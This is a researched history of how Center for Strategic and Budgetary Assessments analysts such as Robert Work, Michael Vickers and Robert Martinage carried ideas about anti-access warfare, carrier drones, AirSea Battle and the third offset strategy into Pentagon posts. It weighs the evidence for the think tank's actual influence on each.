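# Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments alumni in the Pentagon: Robert Work, Thomas Mahnken and others

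## CSBA, its ideas and its ties to the Pentagon before 2006

The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA) is a nonprofit think tank in Washington that studies American defense strategy, military forces and defense budgets. It had only 24 employees in 2024, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), but several of its analysts have taken senior civilian jobs in the Pentagon. Michael Vickers left in 2007 to oversee special operations and later ran defense intelligence. Robert Martinage took a Pentagon post in 2009. Robert Work became deputy secretary of defense in 2014 and led an effort to regain a military lead over China and Russia through artificial intelligence, autonomous machines and other new technology. Thomas Mahnken and Jim Thomas held strategy posts in the Pentagon before joining CSBA.

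The movement of people between government posts and the organizations that advise, supply or lobby the government is usually called the revolving door. These people take their ideas with them. Whether CSBA's ideas became policy this way is harder to establish than it appears from its alumni's careers, because much of its thinking had started inside the Pentagon.

### From budget project to think tank

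CSBA began in 1983 as the Defense Budget Project, which analyzed the cost and politics of the Reagan administration's military build-up. Andrew Krepinevich retired from the Army after twenty-one years to become president of what is now CSBA, according to the author's note in *Why AirSea Battle* (Krepinevich, 2010). He re-founded the project under its present name in 1995 and led it until March 2016. By CSBA's own account, its research widened in those years from budgets to strategy and future warfare. Krepinevich brought the interest in strategy and future warfare with him. In his *Statement Before the Senate Armed Services Committee on Defense Strategy* (Krepinevich, 2015), he recalled that as an officer he had worked for three secretaries of defense and, under Andrew Marshall, in the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon office that would become CSBA's most important intellectual partner.

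CSBA says it receives grants and contracts from governments, companies and foundations. It publishes a list, without amounts, of its sponsors from the past five years. The current list includes the Office of Net Assessment, the Navy, the Air Force, the Marine Corps and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), as well as Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and the defense ministries of Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

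CSBA's tax returns report how much it received but don't name the payers. ProPublica's *Center For Strategic And Budgetary Assessments*, a database page built from those returns, shows CSBA's revenue from "program services", the line where a nonprofit ordinarily reports fees for contract work. This revenue made up between 29% and 74% of each year's total from 2013 to 2021, peaking in 2020 at $3.16 million out of $4.31 million. It fell to 15% in 2022 and almost nothing in 2023, and for 2024 CSBA reported almost all of its $5.25 million as contributions and grants. Pentagon offices are still on the sponsor list, so CSBA seems more likely to have changed its bookkeeping than to have lost a customer.

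Neither line shows Pentagon money separately. Companies and allied governments can also pay for contract research, and a US government grant would count as a contribution. The Pentagon has plainly been a regular paying client. It may well have supplied most of CSBA's income in some years, but these figures cannot prove it. They also start only in 2011. For the period before 2006, particular contracts are better evidence, especially those with the Office of Net Assessment.

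### The Office of Net Assessment and the revolution in military affairs

The Office of Net Assessment is part of the secretary of defense's staff. Under Marshall, its founding director, it compared the long-term military strength of the United States and its rivals and paid outside researchers to help. In the early 1990s its analysts were studying how guided weapons, stealth and new sensors would change war over several decades.

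Krepinevich wrote one of the first answers there in 1992, *The Military-Technical Revolution*. Its hypothesis was that particular technologies alter military effectiveness by interacting with doctrine and organization. Marshall's office and CSBA came to worry that the label "military-technical revolution" put too much weight on hardware, and they adopted a broader one, "the revolution in military affairs." This is the claim that precision weapons, sensors and networks fundamentally change war when combined with new ways of fighting. On this view, an army that adds guided missiles to its old units and plans has not undergone the revolution.

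CSBA claims a fairly modest part in the research, which it says originated within the Office of Net Assessment and was taken up by a small group of organizations, including CSBA. It revised and published the early papers for a public audience and then built on them, for instance in Martinage's *The Revolution in War* (2004). CSBA published Krepinevich's 1992 paper under its own name in 2002, so its catalogue can make the idea look ten years newer than it is and wrongly suggest that it originated at CSBA.

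People outside CSBA were also working on these ideas. The Office of Net Assessment's *Dominating Maneuver Workshop VI Summary Report* describes workshops and games that the Army sponsored to study how maneuver would combine with precision strike, information warfare and space operations. Blackwell (2000), at the contractor Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), reviewed a decade of such events for Marshall's office. In *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, a study from the research organization RAND, Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021) count the phrase among the buzzwords of the period, so an official who used it in 2005 may not have learned it from CSBA.

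### Anti-access and area denial

CSBA has a better claim to a second idea, anti-access/area denial (A2/AD), which follows from the first. If precision weapons and sensors change war, rivals will eventually have them too. A2/AD refers to missiles, sensors and other forces meant to keep an enemy out of a region or stop it from operating freely there. The United States is unusually vulnerable to such forces because it fights far from home. American planners had assumed that it could use airfields and ports near the fighting, control the air and bring in reinforcements quickly.

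Martinage later divided the problem into four parts in an interview published in Small Wars Journal as *The Third Offset Strategy in Historical Context* (2015). Precise missiles threaten airfields, ports and ground installations close to the enemy. Surface ships, including aircraft carriers, have become easier to find and hit near a defended coast. Networked air defenses endanger any aircraft without stealth. American forces also depend on satellites for communication, navigation and reconnaissance, and those satellites are open to attack.

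CSBA's early studies include *The Anti-Access Threat and Theater Air Bases* and *Meeting the Anti-Access and Area-Denial Challenge*. Krepinevich, Barry Watts and Work wrote the second in 2003, six years before Work took office. According to CSBA's history, there was then little consensus that China's modernization posed a serious operational problem. That may be true of China specifically, but the Pentagon had already listed projecting power against anti-access forces as an operational challenge in the September 2001 Quadrennial Defense Review (QDR), its review of strategy and forces, then held every four years. In *Future Warfare 20XX Wargame Series*, Vickers and Martinage (2001) called the challenges in their own games "essentially identical" to those in the QDR, though more virulent.

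### The 20XX wargames

The December 2001 report by Vickers and Martinage is the best evidence of what CSBA's people thought before any of them held high office. They wrote it under contract to the Office of Net Assessment to record the lessons of a five-year series of wargames and workshops. The series began in the same way as the 1992 paper. Vickers wrote a concept paper for the Pentagon in 1993, *A Concept for Theater War in 2020*. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton helped turn it into a table-top game in 1994, and SAIC helped turn that into a full seminar game in November 1995. CSBA, which Vickers joined in 1996, became SAIC's subcontractor late that year. By December 2000 the series consisted of nine major wargames and six workshops.

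The designers set the games in an unspecified year, "20XX", to avoid arguments over dates, though they had roughly 2025 to 2030 in mind. The enemy was a "large peer competitor" modeled on a rising China. It was an autocracy with a strong economy, advanced technology and a shortage of energy and water, and it had absorbed Taiwan before the games began. War started when the competitor invaded an independent Siberian republic for its oil and gas, moved into Kazakhstan, or intervened in an Indonesian civil war. Vickers and Martinage admit that they chose these plots more for the military problems they posed than for their political plausibility. Japan and a unified Korea stayed neutral, which denied the Americans the bases they would have wanted most.

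Each game lasted three or four days and had three or four moves. One or more American teams ("Blue") faced one or more enemy teams ("Red"). Each team had eight to twelve players, mostly mid-ranking officers who worked on future warfare for their services. The designers gave them a description of how war worked in 20XX, a list of forces and some candidate concepts for using them, which the players could adopt or discard. This was meant to stop officers from falling back on current doctrine. Vickers and Martinage complain that in other games about the revolution in military affairs, players received a few new weapons and simply added them to traditional units.

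Three assumptions stayed fixed throughout:

- Nuclear weapons would keep a war between great powers limited.
- Attack would generally beat defense, so that "if you can be seen, you can be killed".
- Stealth would still work.

These gave the competitor its main strength, an area-denial network that reached far out to sea. Satellites, long-range radar, drones and underwater sensors found targets. Submarines, mines, coastal electromagnetic guns and stealthy cruise missiles with a range of up to 4,000 kilometers then attacked them. Together they could sink most non-stealthy surface ships within a few thousand kilometers of the coast. Missile salvos could hit airbases in the region. The American side therefore fought with long-range stealth bombers, missile-carrying submarines and small ground units landed covertly.

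Both sides also fought in space and cyberspace. Each had lasers in orbit, ground-based weapons against satellites, and small maneuvering satellites that could blind or disable an opponent's. Because the United States depended more on space, the players feared a surprise attack there and looked for ways to launch replacement satellites while under attack, such as from submarines. Both sides also kept specialist forces to attack computer networks. An aggressor might plant malicious code in peacetime and trigger it when the fighting began. Vickers and Martinage write that this capability would be very hard to measure in advance, since a handful of programmers in a small office building could produce it.

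Unmanned machines did much of the fighting. "Highly autonomous" drones had taken over many of the jobs of manned aircraft, including reconnaissance and strikes deep in enemy territory. In the heaviest American ground unit, only one in four of the main combat vehicles carried a crew. The report quotes two people on the autonomy of an armed drone that Boeing was then developing for DARPA and the Air Force. Colonel Michael Leahy, the program manager, expected it to detect targets, work out with the other drones in its flight which should attack, and choose the weapon, all without an operator's intervention. George Muellner of Boeing said a human would consent to each use of weapons and supervise three or four aircraft at once. The two accounts differ on whether the drone or a human decides to fire, the question that would matter most when the Pentagon turned to artificial intelligence.

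These games could not show that the assumptions were right, because Vickers and Martinage deliberately held them constant. They warn against drawing too much from the results and find it unsurprising that players in such a world prized stealthy, long-range aircraft. Some of the players' choices did surprise them. In the first game, players pulled soldiers in powered robotic suits out of larger units and sent them in small teams to hunt missile launchers. In the second, players proposed a large stealthy aircraft that would launch, refuel and rearm a dozen or more small combat drones, and the designers added it to later games.

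The report recommends more B-2 stealth bombers, faster and larger armed-drone programs for the Air Force and Navy, more Global Hawk surveillance drones and a stealthy successor, and prototypes of stealthy transports and tankers. These recommendations are specific enough to check against later budgets.

### Posts and careers

The power to act on such a list depended on rank. The president nominates the deputy secretary, the under secretaries and the assistant secretaries, and the Senate must confirm them. The deputy secretary, second only to the secretary of defense, manages the department from day to day and can sign directives and settle budget disputes among the services. An under secretary of defense runs one broad function. As under secretary for intelligence, Vickers had authority over the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's other intelligence organizations, according to his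 official Department of Defense biography, *Michael G. Vickers*. The under secretary of the Navy, by contrast, is the deputy head of a single military department.

An assistant secretary of defense has a narrower field, such as special operations. A deputy assistant secretary ranks one level lower, and the department makes the appointment without a Senate vote. Deputy assistant secretaries can still help write important strategy documents, though someone else approves them. CSBA's *Jim Thomas*, a staff biography, credits Thomas with leading the 2005–2006 QDR and being the principal author of its report to Congress.

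The table shows the five careers. Work's dates come from the Department of Defense's *Robert O. Work* and from Gentile and colleagues. Mahnken's come mainly from CSBA's *Thomas G. Mahnken*. The date Thomas joined CSBA comes from CSBA, and the later CSBA dates come from tax data at ProPublica.

| Person | At CSBA | Main Pentagon posts | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Vickers | 1996–2007 | Assistant secretary for special operations, 2007–2011; under secretary for intelligence, from 2011 | CSBA to Pentagon |
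| Robert Work | 2002–2009 | Under secretary of the Navy, 2009–2013; deputy secretary of defense, 2014–2017 | CSBA to Pentagon, the second time from another think tank |
| Robert Martinage | By 2001; again in 2014–2015 | Principal deputy assistant secretary for special operations, from 2009; deputy under secretary of the Navy, 2010–2013 | CSBA to Pentagon and back |
| Jim Thomas | 2009–2016 | Various posts from 1993, the last as deputy assistant secretary for resources and plans | Pentagon to CSBA |
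| Thomas Mahnken | President since March 2016 | Office of Net Assessment; deputy assistant secretary for policy planning, 2006–2009 | Pentagon to CSBA |

In both of his Pentagon jobs, Martinage worked under a former CSBA colleague, first Vickers and then Work. Before joining CSBA, Vickers had served in the Army Special Forces and the CIA, and Work had spent 27 years in the Marine Corps. Either man could have formed his views during that earlier service.

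### A test for influence

A career shows that a person had the opportunity to carry an idea into government. To find out whether it happened, each idea has to face four questions:

1. Was it in CSBA's writing before the person took office?
2. Did that person push it once there?
3. Did it become an order or a budget line?
4. Did others hold it independently?

The fourth question is the hardest to answer, because CSBA and the Office of Net Assessment shared people, contracts and drafts for a decade. The 2001 QDR shows the difficulty. Its operational challenges matched those of the 20XX games, which had finished nine months earlier, so the answer to the first question is yes. But CSBA's alumni cannot be credited with the match. Vickers, Martinage and Work were all still outside the Pentagon's civilian leadership. Jim Thomas was one of the officials who took a leading part in developing the review's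 strategy, but he did not go to work for CSBA until eight years later.

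## Special operations, policy planning and the Navy, 2006–2013

CSBA's people were much more directly involved in the next Quadrennial Defense Review, which the Pentagon published on February 6, 2006. Thomas ran it from inside the department. Vickers, then at CSBA, was the defense secretary's senior adviser for it, according to *Mr. Michael G. Vickers*, a short biography from those years by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Work also took part while at CSBA. The review ordered a large expansion of special operations forces and a long-range drone for aircraft carriers. Both men took office after the review, and there Vickers oversaw the expansion and Work dealt with the drone.

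### Vickers and special operations

Special operations forces include the Army's Special Forces and Rangers, the Navy SEALs and several secret counterterrorism units. They come under U.S. Special Operations Command (SOCOM). In June 2006 Vickers (2006), in *SOCOM's Missions and Roles*, testimony to a House subcommittee, went through what the Pentagon had already decided:

- a third more active-duty Special Forces battalions, which train local forces and fight alongside them
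- a third more squadrons in the secret units that hunt terrorists
- a fourth company in each Ranger battalion, also an increase of a third
- a third more capacity for psychological operations and civil affairs
- a new Marine special operations command and a new Air Force drone squadron

SOCOM's budget had nearly doubled since the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Vickers expected it to grow by more than 50 percent over the current planning period. The 2007 budget already included money for the review's decisions.

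The Senate confirmed Vickers as assistant secretary on July 23, 2007. Despite the special operations title, the job also covered conventional and nuclear forces. That September he told reporters that his basic priority for military capabilities was to carry out the 2006 review. Kruzel (2007), in *Special Operations Official Sets Priorities for Future*, put the planned growth at roughly 13,000 operators over five to six years, and Vickers expected units to grow by about a third by 2013. These figures added a timetable to the expansion decided in 2006, so the largest item in his record as assistant secretary predates his appointment by seventeen months.

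A later biography, George Mason University's *Mike Vickers*, credits him with having "conceived and led" the largest expansion of special operations forces in American history. Vickers did lead much of it, but he could have conceived it only as an outside adviser to the review, and neither biography describes his advice. If he did persuade the secretary, CSBA's influence came through his consulting rather than through a Pentagon post.

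Vickers's proposals in the same testimony are a better test, because the government had not yet adopted them. He expected the war on terrorism to move mainly to countries with which the United States was not at war, and he wanted to fight it there indirectly and in secret. He proposed lending special operators to the CIA so that they could use its legal authority for covert action. He also wanted to raise annual spending under Section 1208, a law that lets special operators support local forces, to several hundred million dollars, and to put a single special operations commander in each theater in charge of both secret and acknowledged units. He was less sure about a new command for unconventional warfare under a three-star officer, since it might tie up scarce people and duplicate an existing headquarters.

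Vickers's CIA proposal came closest to what happened. In May 2011 Navy SEALs killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan under the CIA's authority, the kind of arrangement Vickers had described five years earlier. George Mason University credits him with a major policy and planning role in the operation. But he had also testified in 2006 that the military's Joint Special Operations Command already worked closely with the CIA, so officials could have arrived at the arrangement without him. He had less success with Section 1208. Congress raised the limit in small steps, and it was still below $100 million a year when he left the Pentagon in 2015.

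His other work is closer to the 20XX wargames. As assistant secretary he oversaw investments in long-range strike and undersea warfare, which the games' American teams had relied on most. As under secretary for intelligence from 2011, he worked on satellites, cyber forces, human intelligence and "penetrating" drones, which can enter defended airspace. The 2001 wargame report had called for a stealthy successor to the Global Hawk, so he held that idea before he took office. But the Pentagon keeps most such aircraft secret, and a biography is weak evidence of who started a program.

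### His advice on Iraq

Vickers lost his biggest argument of these years before he entered the Pentagon. Grossman (2007) reported in *Bush's Special Ops Pick Sees Post-Surge Strategy 'Coming Soon' to Iraq* that President George W. Bush met privately with Vickers twice in 2006 to hear his advice on Iraq. Vickers opposed making extra American troops the center of the strategy. He argued that security in Iraq depended on its politics, and that no number of troops would be enough if Iraqis could not settle their political problems.

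He wanted to hand responsibility to Iraqi forces sooner and to at least double the number of Americans advising them, then about 3,200. He also wanted better advisers, chosen competitively, and more effort on the police. He pointed out that the United States had once had 16,000 advisers in South Vietnam, a country of 17 million people, while Iraq had more than 27 million. Even a doubled force would have given Iraq only about a quarter as many advisers per person.

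Bush instead sent more than 20,000 additional troops in the 2007 "surge", and then nominated Vickers anyway. By June Vickers had softened his position. He told Grossman that he did not oppose a temporary surge and that it had brought partial benefits, including better security in Anbar province, but that advising Iraqi forces would have to be the main effort afterwards. No senator raised his earlier criticism at the confirmation hearing.

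The president evidently hired Vickers without taking his advice. That advice probably owed more to Vickers's earlier career than to CSBA. In the 1980s he had been the main strategist for the CIA program that armed Afghan fighters against the Soviet army, a clear example of the indirect approach.

### Thomas and Mahnken

Thomas and Mahnken, by contrast, worked at the Pentagon before they joined CSBA. Thomas was responsible there for developing the defense strategy, planning conventional forces and overseeing war plans, according to a witness biography published by the U.S. House of Representatives. He then worked at Applied Minds, a private research and development company, before joining CSBA in 2009. His contributions to the 2006 review therefore do not count as the work of a CSBA alumnus, however much they resembled CSBA's own writing.

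Mahnken was deputy assistant secretary for policy planning from 2006 to 2009, according to a Navy Department Library biography. The holder of that post prepares planning documents, including the defense strategy, the guidance commanders follow when they write war plans, and the scenarios the services use to work out how many forces they need. The job carries little power to buy anything, but a scenario about a war with China can justify very different purchases from one about an insurgency.

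Mahnken was a contributing author of the 2006 QDR and the main author of the 2008 National Defense Strategy (NDS). The 2008 NDS made winning the "Long War" against violent extremists the central objective for the foreseeable future and treated China as a power to hedge against. Its order of priorities was roughly that of the 2006 QDR and very different from that of the 2018 NDS.

Mahnken had already written strategy for the Pentagon when CSBA hired him as president, so this work cannot show that an alumnus brought CSBA's ideas into government. Similar ideas in the 2008 strategy and CSBA's later reports may simply be his.

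### Martinage's two posts

Martinage went from CSBA into government. As principal deputy to Vickers from 2009, he worked on special operations, irregular warfare, counterterrorism and the training of foreign forces. His Navy post from 2010, according to Small Wars Journal, involved advising on defense and foreign policy, the fleet's readiness, the oversight of intelligence work and "special programs", which are highly secret projects.

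He was well placed to promote CSBA's ideas, but both jobs consisted largely of advising someone else, and advisers seldom sign orders that would document their influence. His influence in these years is hard to separate from that of Vickers and Work, who already agreed with him on much.

### The carrier drone

The long-range carrier drone is the easiest of these ideas to trace, because Work argued for it at CSBA and later had the power to decide its future. The Pentagon's interest predated his. DARPA had started a program for unmanned combat aircraft in the late 1990s, and the 2006 review directed the Navy to develop a longer-range unmanned carrier aircraft that could refuel in flight.

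*The Unmanned Combat Air System Carrier Demonstration Program* (Ehrhard and Work, 2007) started from that order, and *Range, Persistence, Stealth, and Networking* (Ehrhard and Work, 2008) expanded the argument to book length. A carrier's crewed aircraft were best suited to targets between 200 and 450 nautical miles away (about 370 to 830 kilometers), and pilot fatigue limited their missions to about ten hours. A carrier facing A2/AD forces would have to stay much farther out, where its aircraft could not reach the enemy.

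A stealthy drone could strike targets 1,500 nautical miles from the ship without refueling. With refueling, it could stay in the air for 50 to 100 hours and keep up patrols more than 3,000 nautical miles away. In Ehrhard and Work's example, drones launched from a carrier at Pearl Harbor during a crisis over Taiwan could cover the 4,440 nautical miles to the Taiwan Strait in about ten hours, at 450 knots and with two refuelings. They could then stay for over six hours before refueling again. A carrier steaming at 30 knots would need more than five days to bring its crewed aircraft within range.

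The arithmetic is correct, but the example depends on tankers waiting at the right places over the Pacific and on the drones surviving advanced Chinese air defenses over the strait. The proposal therefore required stealth, which is expensive.

Ehrhard and Work expected the Navy to be the main obstacle. In the 1960s it had lost more than half of its 746 unmanned DASH anti-submarine helicopters to accidents and control failures. Carrier aviators doubted that a drone could operate safely on a crowded flight deck and insisted that it "earn" its way aboard. The program also lacked defenders in budget disputes. Ehrhard and Work warned of what Thomas, who had not yet joined CSBA, had called "defense infanticide", in which established programs take the money a new one needs to survive.

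For 2007 the Navy asked Congress for $239 million for its unmanned carrier aircraft program. A Senate committee cut the request to zero, and the final bill provided $100 million, which delayed the planned carrier tests from 2011 to 2013. In August 2007 the Navy gave Northrop Grumman a $636 million contract for a demonstration. The company's tailless X-47B had beaten Boeing's X-45C, according to Defense Industry Daily's *UCLASS to be Descoped for CBARS Conversion AKA MQ-25 Stingray*. The X-47B took off from a carrier and landed on one in 2013, shortly after Work left the Navy, which answered the aviators' most basic objection.

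Unlike the demonstrator, the Navy's planned follow-on, the Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike system (UCLASS), was meant for combat. Its requirements began to loosen while Work was under secretary. In April 2011 the council of senior officers that approves military requirements endorsed a long-endurance, survivable aircraft for surveillance and precision strike. Two months later, according to a U.S. Navy budget document, the council told the service to weigh endurance, payload, speed, sensors and survivability against cost. Work's part in that decision is unclear, but he kept arguing for drones in office. In July 2011 he asked whether the Navy could buy fewer F-35 fighters and more unmanned aircraft.

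Over the following years the planned aircraft became less ambitious, as the Congressional Research Service's *History of the Navy UCLASS Program Requirements* (2015) recounts. The dispute was over whether it should mainly be a scout that patrolled safe skies or a bomber that could get past modern air defenses. CSBA's *The Next Carrier Air Wing* argued for the bomber. It objected that the Navy's version lacked all-round stealth, could not refuel in flight and might carry only 1,000 pounds of weapons, so that it would take four or more to do the work of one aircraft of the kind CSBA wanted. Martinage, by then back at CSBA, testified when a U.S. House subcommittee examined the program. The House Armed Services Committee moved to withhold money until the defense secretary certified the requirements, and the Hudson Institute's *Getting Unmanned Naval Aviation Right* urged the Senate to do the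 same.

Work returned to the Pentagon as deputy secretary in the middle of this dispute. He held up the Navy's request for proposals while he studied the question, according to Breaking Defense's *Crunch Time For UCLASS* (2014). In late 2015 he decided against the aircraft he had championed at CSBA and, in coordination with the Navy, redirected the program toward a fleet of unmanned tankers, a decision he later explained in Aerospace America.

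In 2018 Boeing won a contract worth up to $805.3 million for four of those tankers, the MQ-25A Stingray. The Navy expected the Stingray to enter service by 2024, according to NAVAIR's *Navy awards Boeing $805.3 million contract to design, build MQ-25A Stingray*. The first production-model aircraft did not fly until April 25, 2026. By then the Navy had delayed entry into service to 2026, then to 2027, and then to February 2029. The Navy plans to buy 76 Stingrays, Defense One's *Navy's drone refueler notches first flight* (2026) reported.

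The program has moved faster since. The Navy approved low-rate production in May 2026, as Lobeda (2026) announced in *Navy's MQ-25A Stingray secures Milestone C approval*. In September it ordered the first three production aircraft for $562 million, with deliveries from 2029, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Marynarka wojenna USA znalazła rozwiązanie ważnego problemu. Odpowiedzią jest dron* (2026). In October the crew of a carrier in the Pacific used a satellite link to control a test aircraft more than 2,100 miles away in Illinois. Seapower Magazine's *MQ-25A Remotely Controlled By At-Sea Aircraft Carrier Control Station* (2026) describes that test, which relates to the "networking" in the 2008 study's title. The Navy was preparing the Stingray's first trip to a carrier in November, and Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom* mentions plans for wider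 roles.

The tanker gives crewed fighters more range and frees the F/A-18s that now refuel other aircraft to fly strike missions, but it doesn't give the carrier what CSBA's proposal was meant to provide, a stealthy aircraft that can wait for days over a defended target. Robert Work had as good a chance of getting that aircraft built as any CSBA analyst is likely to have. He had published the idea in detail and spent almost four years as the Navy's second-ranking civilian. He then became deputy secretary of defense and made the final decision against the aircraft.

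### AirSea Battle

The Navy and Air Force started work on AirSea Battle, their concept for fighting an opponent with strong A2/AD forces, before CSBA did, though the think tank is often credited with it. CSBA published two reports on the concept in 2010. Krepinevich's *Why AirSea Battle* set out the problem, and *AirSea Battle: A Point-of-Departure Operational Concept*, by Jan van Tol, Mark Gunzinger, Krepinevich and Thomas, proposed a way to fight.

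| Date | Pentagon | CSBA |
|---|---|---|
| September 2009 | The Air Force and Navy chiefs, Norton Schwartz and Gary Roughead, sign a classified agreement to develop the concept | |
| February 2010 | The QDR announces that the two services are developing it | *Why AirSea Battle* |
| May 2010 | | *A Point-of-Departure Operational Concept* |

CSBA's reports therefore cannot have caused the agreement. Its earlier work may have helped, since Krepinevich, Watts and Work had described the A2/AD problem in 2003. Work had been at the Navy for four months when the chiefs signed, so he had an opportunity to influence the agreement, but there is no evidence here that he did. CSBA's clearest contribution was to publish a detailed version of the concept while the official one was still secret. Outsiders then argued about CSBA's version as though it were the Pentagon's.

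In that version, a war with China begins with a Chinese missile attack. American and allied forces first try to survive it and limit the damage, for example by dispersing aircraft and hardening bases. They then blind the Chinese military by attacking the satellites, radars and command links that find targets for its missiles. Next they attack the long-range missile forces, then try to take the initiative at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. If the war drags on, they blockade China's seaborne trade from a distance while American industry builds more precision weapons.

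Many of the radars, command posts and missile launchers are on the Chinese mainland. Critics objected that bombing them could start a nuclear war, since Chinese leaders might mistake an attack on their command network for an attempt to disable their nuclear forces. In 2012, T. X. Hammes of the National Defense University proposed an alternative, "Offshore Control", which relied on a distant blockade and no strikes on the mainland. In its concept, CSBA assumed that nuclear deterrence would hold on both sides. The 20XX games were based on a similar assumption, so they could not test the objection either.

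Defenders replied that China could fire from the mainland indefinitely if it knew the United States would never strike back there. Martinage made a different argument when his Small Wars Journal interviewer asked whether threatening an opponent's land-based forces would encourage it to strike first. He said the existing arrangement was already dangerous because, in a crisis, the United States would rush forces to vulnerable bases and an opponent would be tempted to destroy them before they could act. Making those forces harder to hit, he said, would reduce the temptation.

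This is a good argument for dispersing and protecting American forces, but it doesn't justify early strikes on the mainland. Such strikes could give China its own reason to fire first, before it lost its missiles. Martinage acknowledged part of the difficulty when he discussed Russia, where he thought rolling back an A2/AD network would be slow and carry a serious risk of escalation. He also called AirSea Battle only one of many possible concepts. The interview appeared in January 2015, the month the Pentagon dropped the name and folded the work into a broader joint concept that included the Army and Marines.

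## Robert Work as deputy secretary and the third offset strategy, 2014–2017

Robert Work had been deputy secretary of defense for eight months when the Pentagon dropped the AirSea Battle name. By then he was promoting a larger project, the third offset strategy, which he hoped would restore a military lead over China and Russia through new technology, new ways of fighting and changes in how the Pentagon operated. In December 2016 the host of an event at Brookings (2016) introduced him as the father of the concept and mentioned his years at CSBA. Work learned some of it there and found other parts elsewhere, and CSBA's own report on the subject appeared after he had announced the policy.

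### The first two offsets

An offset strategy uses a strength in one area to make up for an enemy's strength in another. Work explained the history in a January 2015 speech, printed in Work and Palomeros's *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies* (2015). In the early 1950s President Eisenhower estimated that the United States and its allies needed 92 divisions to have any chance of stopping 175 Soviet divisions in Europe. They could not afford that many, so he relied on nuclear weapons, in which the United States had a large lead. The Soviet Union then built up its own nuclear forces, and by the 1970s the American threat to answer an invasion with nuclear weapons was no longer credible.

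The second offset relied on precision weapons and stealth. A Pentagon research planning program begun in 1973 recommended conventional weapons accurate enough to land almost exactly on their targets. Under Defense Secretary Harold Brown and his research chief, William Perry, DARPA combined such weapons with airborne sensors in a project called Assault Breaker. The sensors would find Soviet tanks far behind the front, and ballistic missiles would scatter guided anti-tank munitions over them. DARPA demonstrated the system in 1982. According to Work, the head of the Soviet General Staff concluded within two years that such weapons could be as destructive as tactical nuclear ones.

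Work argued that China and Russia had since studied how the United States fought and had built precision missiles, sensors and networks of their own. This time the United States had to offset an enemy's technology rather than the size of its forces.

This account makes the history tidier than it was. As Gentile and colleagues point out, nobody in the Eisenhower administration spoke of a "first offset", and no Soviet invasion ever tested either strategy. American precision weapons did very well against Iraq in 1991, but Iraq's army was far weaker than the Soviet one. Mahnken and Watts were among the analysts who questioned what that war had proved, in a 1997 article. Stephanie O'Sullivan, the second-ranking US intelligence official in Work's time, thought the "myth" of the earlier offsets was useful anyway because it encouraged people to think differently. That is a fair defense of using the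 story to motivate officials, but it gives no reason to expect the third offset strategy to succeed.

### Artificial intelligence and human-machine teaming

Work expected the next advantage to come from artificial intelligence and autonomy, the ability of machines to act without step-by-step human control. He wanted to use both throughout the "battle network", the sensors, command posts and weapons a modern force fights with. AI would sort surveillance data, help commanders understand a battle sooner than the enemy did, and speed up targeting. He believed China and Russia now planned to win by attacking this network rather than by destroying American weapons one at a time.

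In December 2015 Work named five priorities in a speech at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. They included learning machines and "human-machine collaboration", in which computers help people make decisions, according to MITRE's *Third Offset Strategy*. Work's example was the F-35 fighter, whose computers combine data from many sensors and display the result on the pilot's helmet. In "human-machine combat teaming", people work alongside a separate unmanned machine. His examples were pairs of aircraft the military already had: the Army's Apache helicopter with the Gray Eagle drone, and the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft with the Triton drone. The drone can search for many hours or fly ahead into danger, while the crew decides how to respond to what it finds.

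In these examples, a person decides whether to fire, as George Muellner of Boeing had expected in 2001. Work said publicly that the United States would not delegate that decision to machines. He made an exception for defenses that must react faster than people can, and he worried that a rival might be willing to delegate more.

### Where the ideas came from

Most of this was already in *20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age*, which Work wrote with Shawn Brimley, a former White House strategist. CNAS published it in January 2014, during the year or so Work ran that think tank between his two Pentagon posts. Work and Brimley argued that the American near-monopoly on guided weapons and battle networks was ending. In the next era, they wrote, sensors would be everywhere, and unmanned and autonomous systems would fight on land, at sea and in the air. They expected civilian companies to develop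 much of the technology, so other countries might adopt it sooner than the slow-moving Pentagon.

The title echoes CSBA's 20XX wargames, and Gentile and colleagues see "a meaningful continuity" between the two. Work joined CSBA after the games had ended, but he studied them there. This link is the best evidence that CSBA shaped the third offset, since autonomous drones already did much of the fighting in the games. CSBA shares credit for the games with the Office of Net Assessment.

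Paul Kaminski, who had worked for Perry in the 1970s and helped develop stealth aircraft, supplied the name. In a talk posted on YouTube on January 22, 2014, he described an "offset strategy" that the United States had used twice. Work watched the video, spoke to Kaminski and found the narrative "hook" he needed in the idea. *20YY* came out the same month, so the talk probably gave Work a way to present views he already held.

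Once Work knew that the White House would nominate him, he also consulted Perry and Andrew Marshall. He concluded from the second offset that senior leaders had to drive the change, that it should address specific military problems, and that small successes would win over the services better than orders would. He later tried out his ideas on officials, including Vickers, and on scholars of international relations such as John Mearsheimer and Eliot Cohen.

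The influence of the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, is harder to date. Gentile and colleagues write that its *Summer Study on Autonomy* convinced Work that autonomy would be a key part of any offset, and they place this among his studies between June and November 2014. But the board published the study in June 2016, and Work had made the same case in *20YY* before he took office, so the study cannot have been the source of his thinking in 2014. He may have heard the board's findings before publication, and they may have strengthened his conviction. The most likely explanation is that the RAND account, which draws on interviews from 2019, puts the study's influence too early.

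### CSBA's version of the strategy

Martinage returned to CSBA in 2014, and on October 27 he published the think tank's own proposal, *Toward a New Offset Strategy* (Martinage, 2014). The paper began with the vulnerability of bases, ships, satellites and non-stealthy aircraft, which he discussed again in his Small Wars Journal interview three months later. He thought these weaknesses would tempt an enemy to strike first in a crisis, cause allies to lose confidence in American promises, and make the United States spend far more on defending itself than its rivals spent on attacking it.

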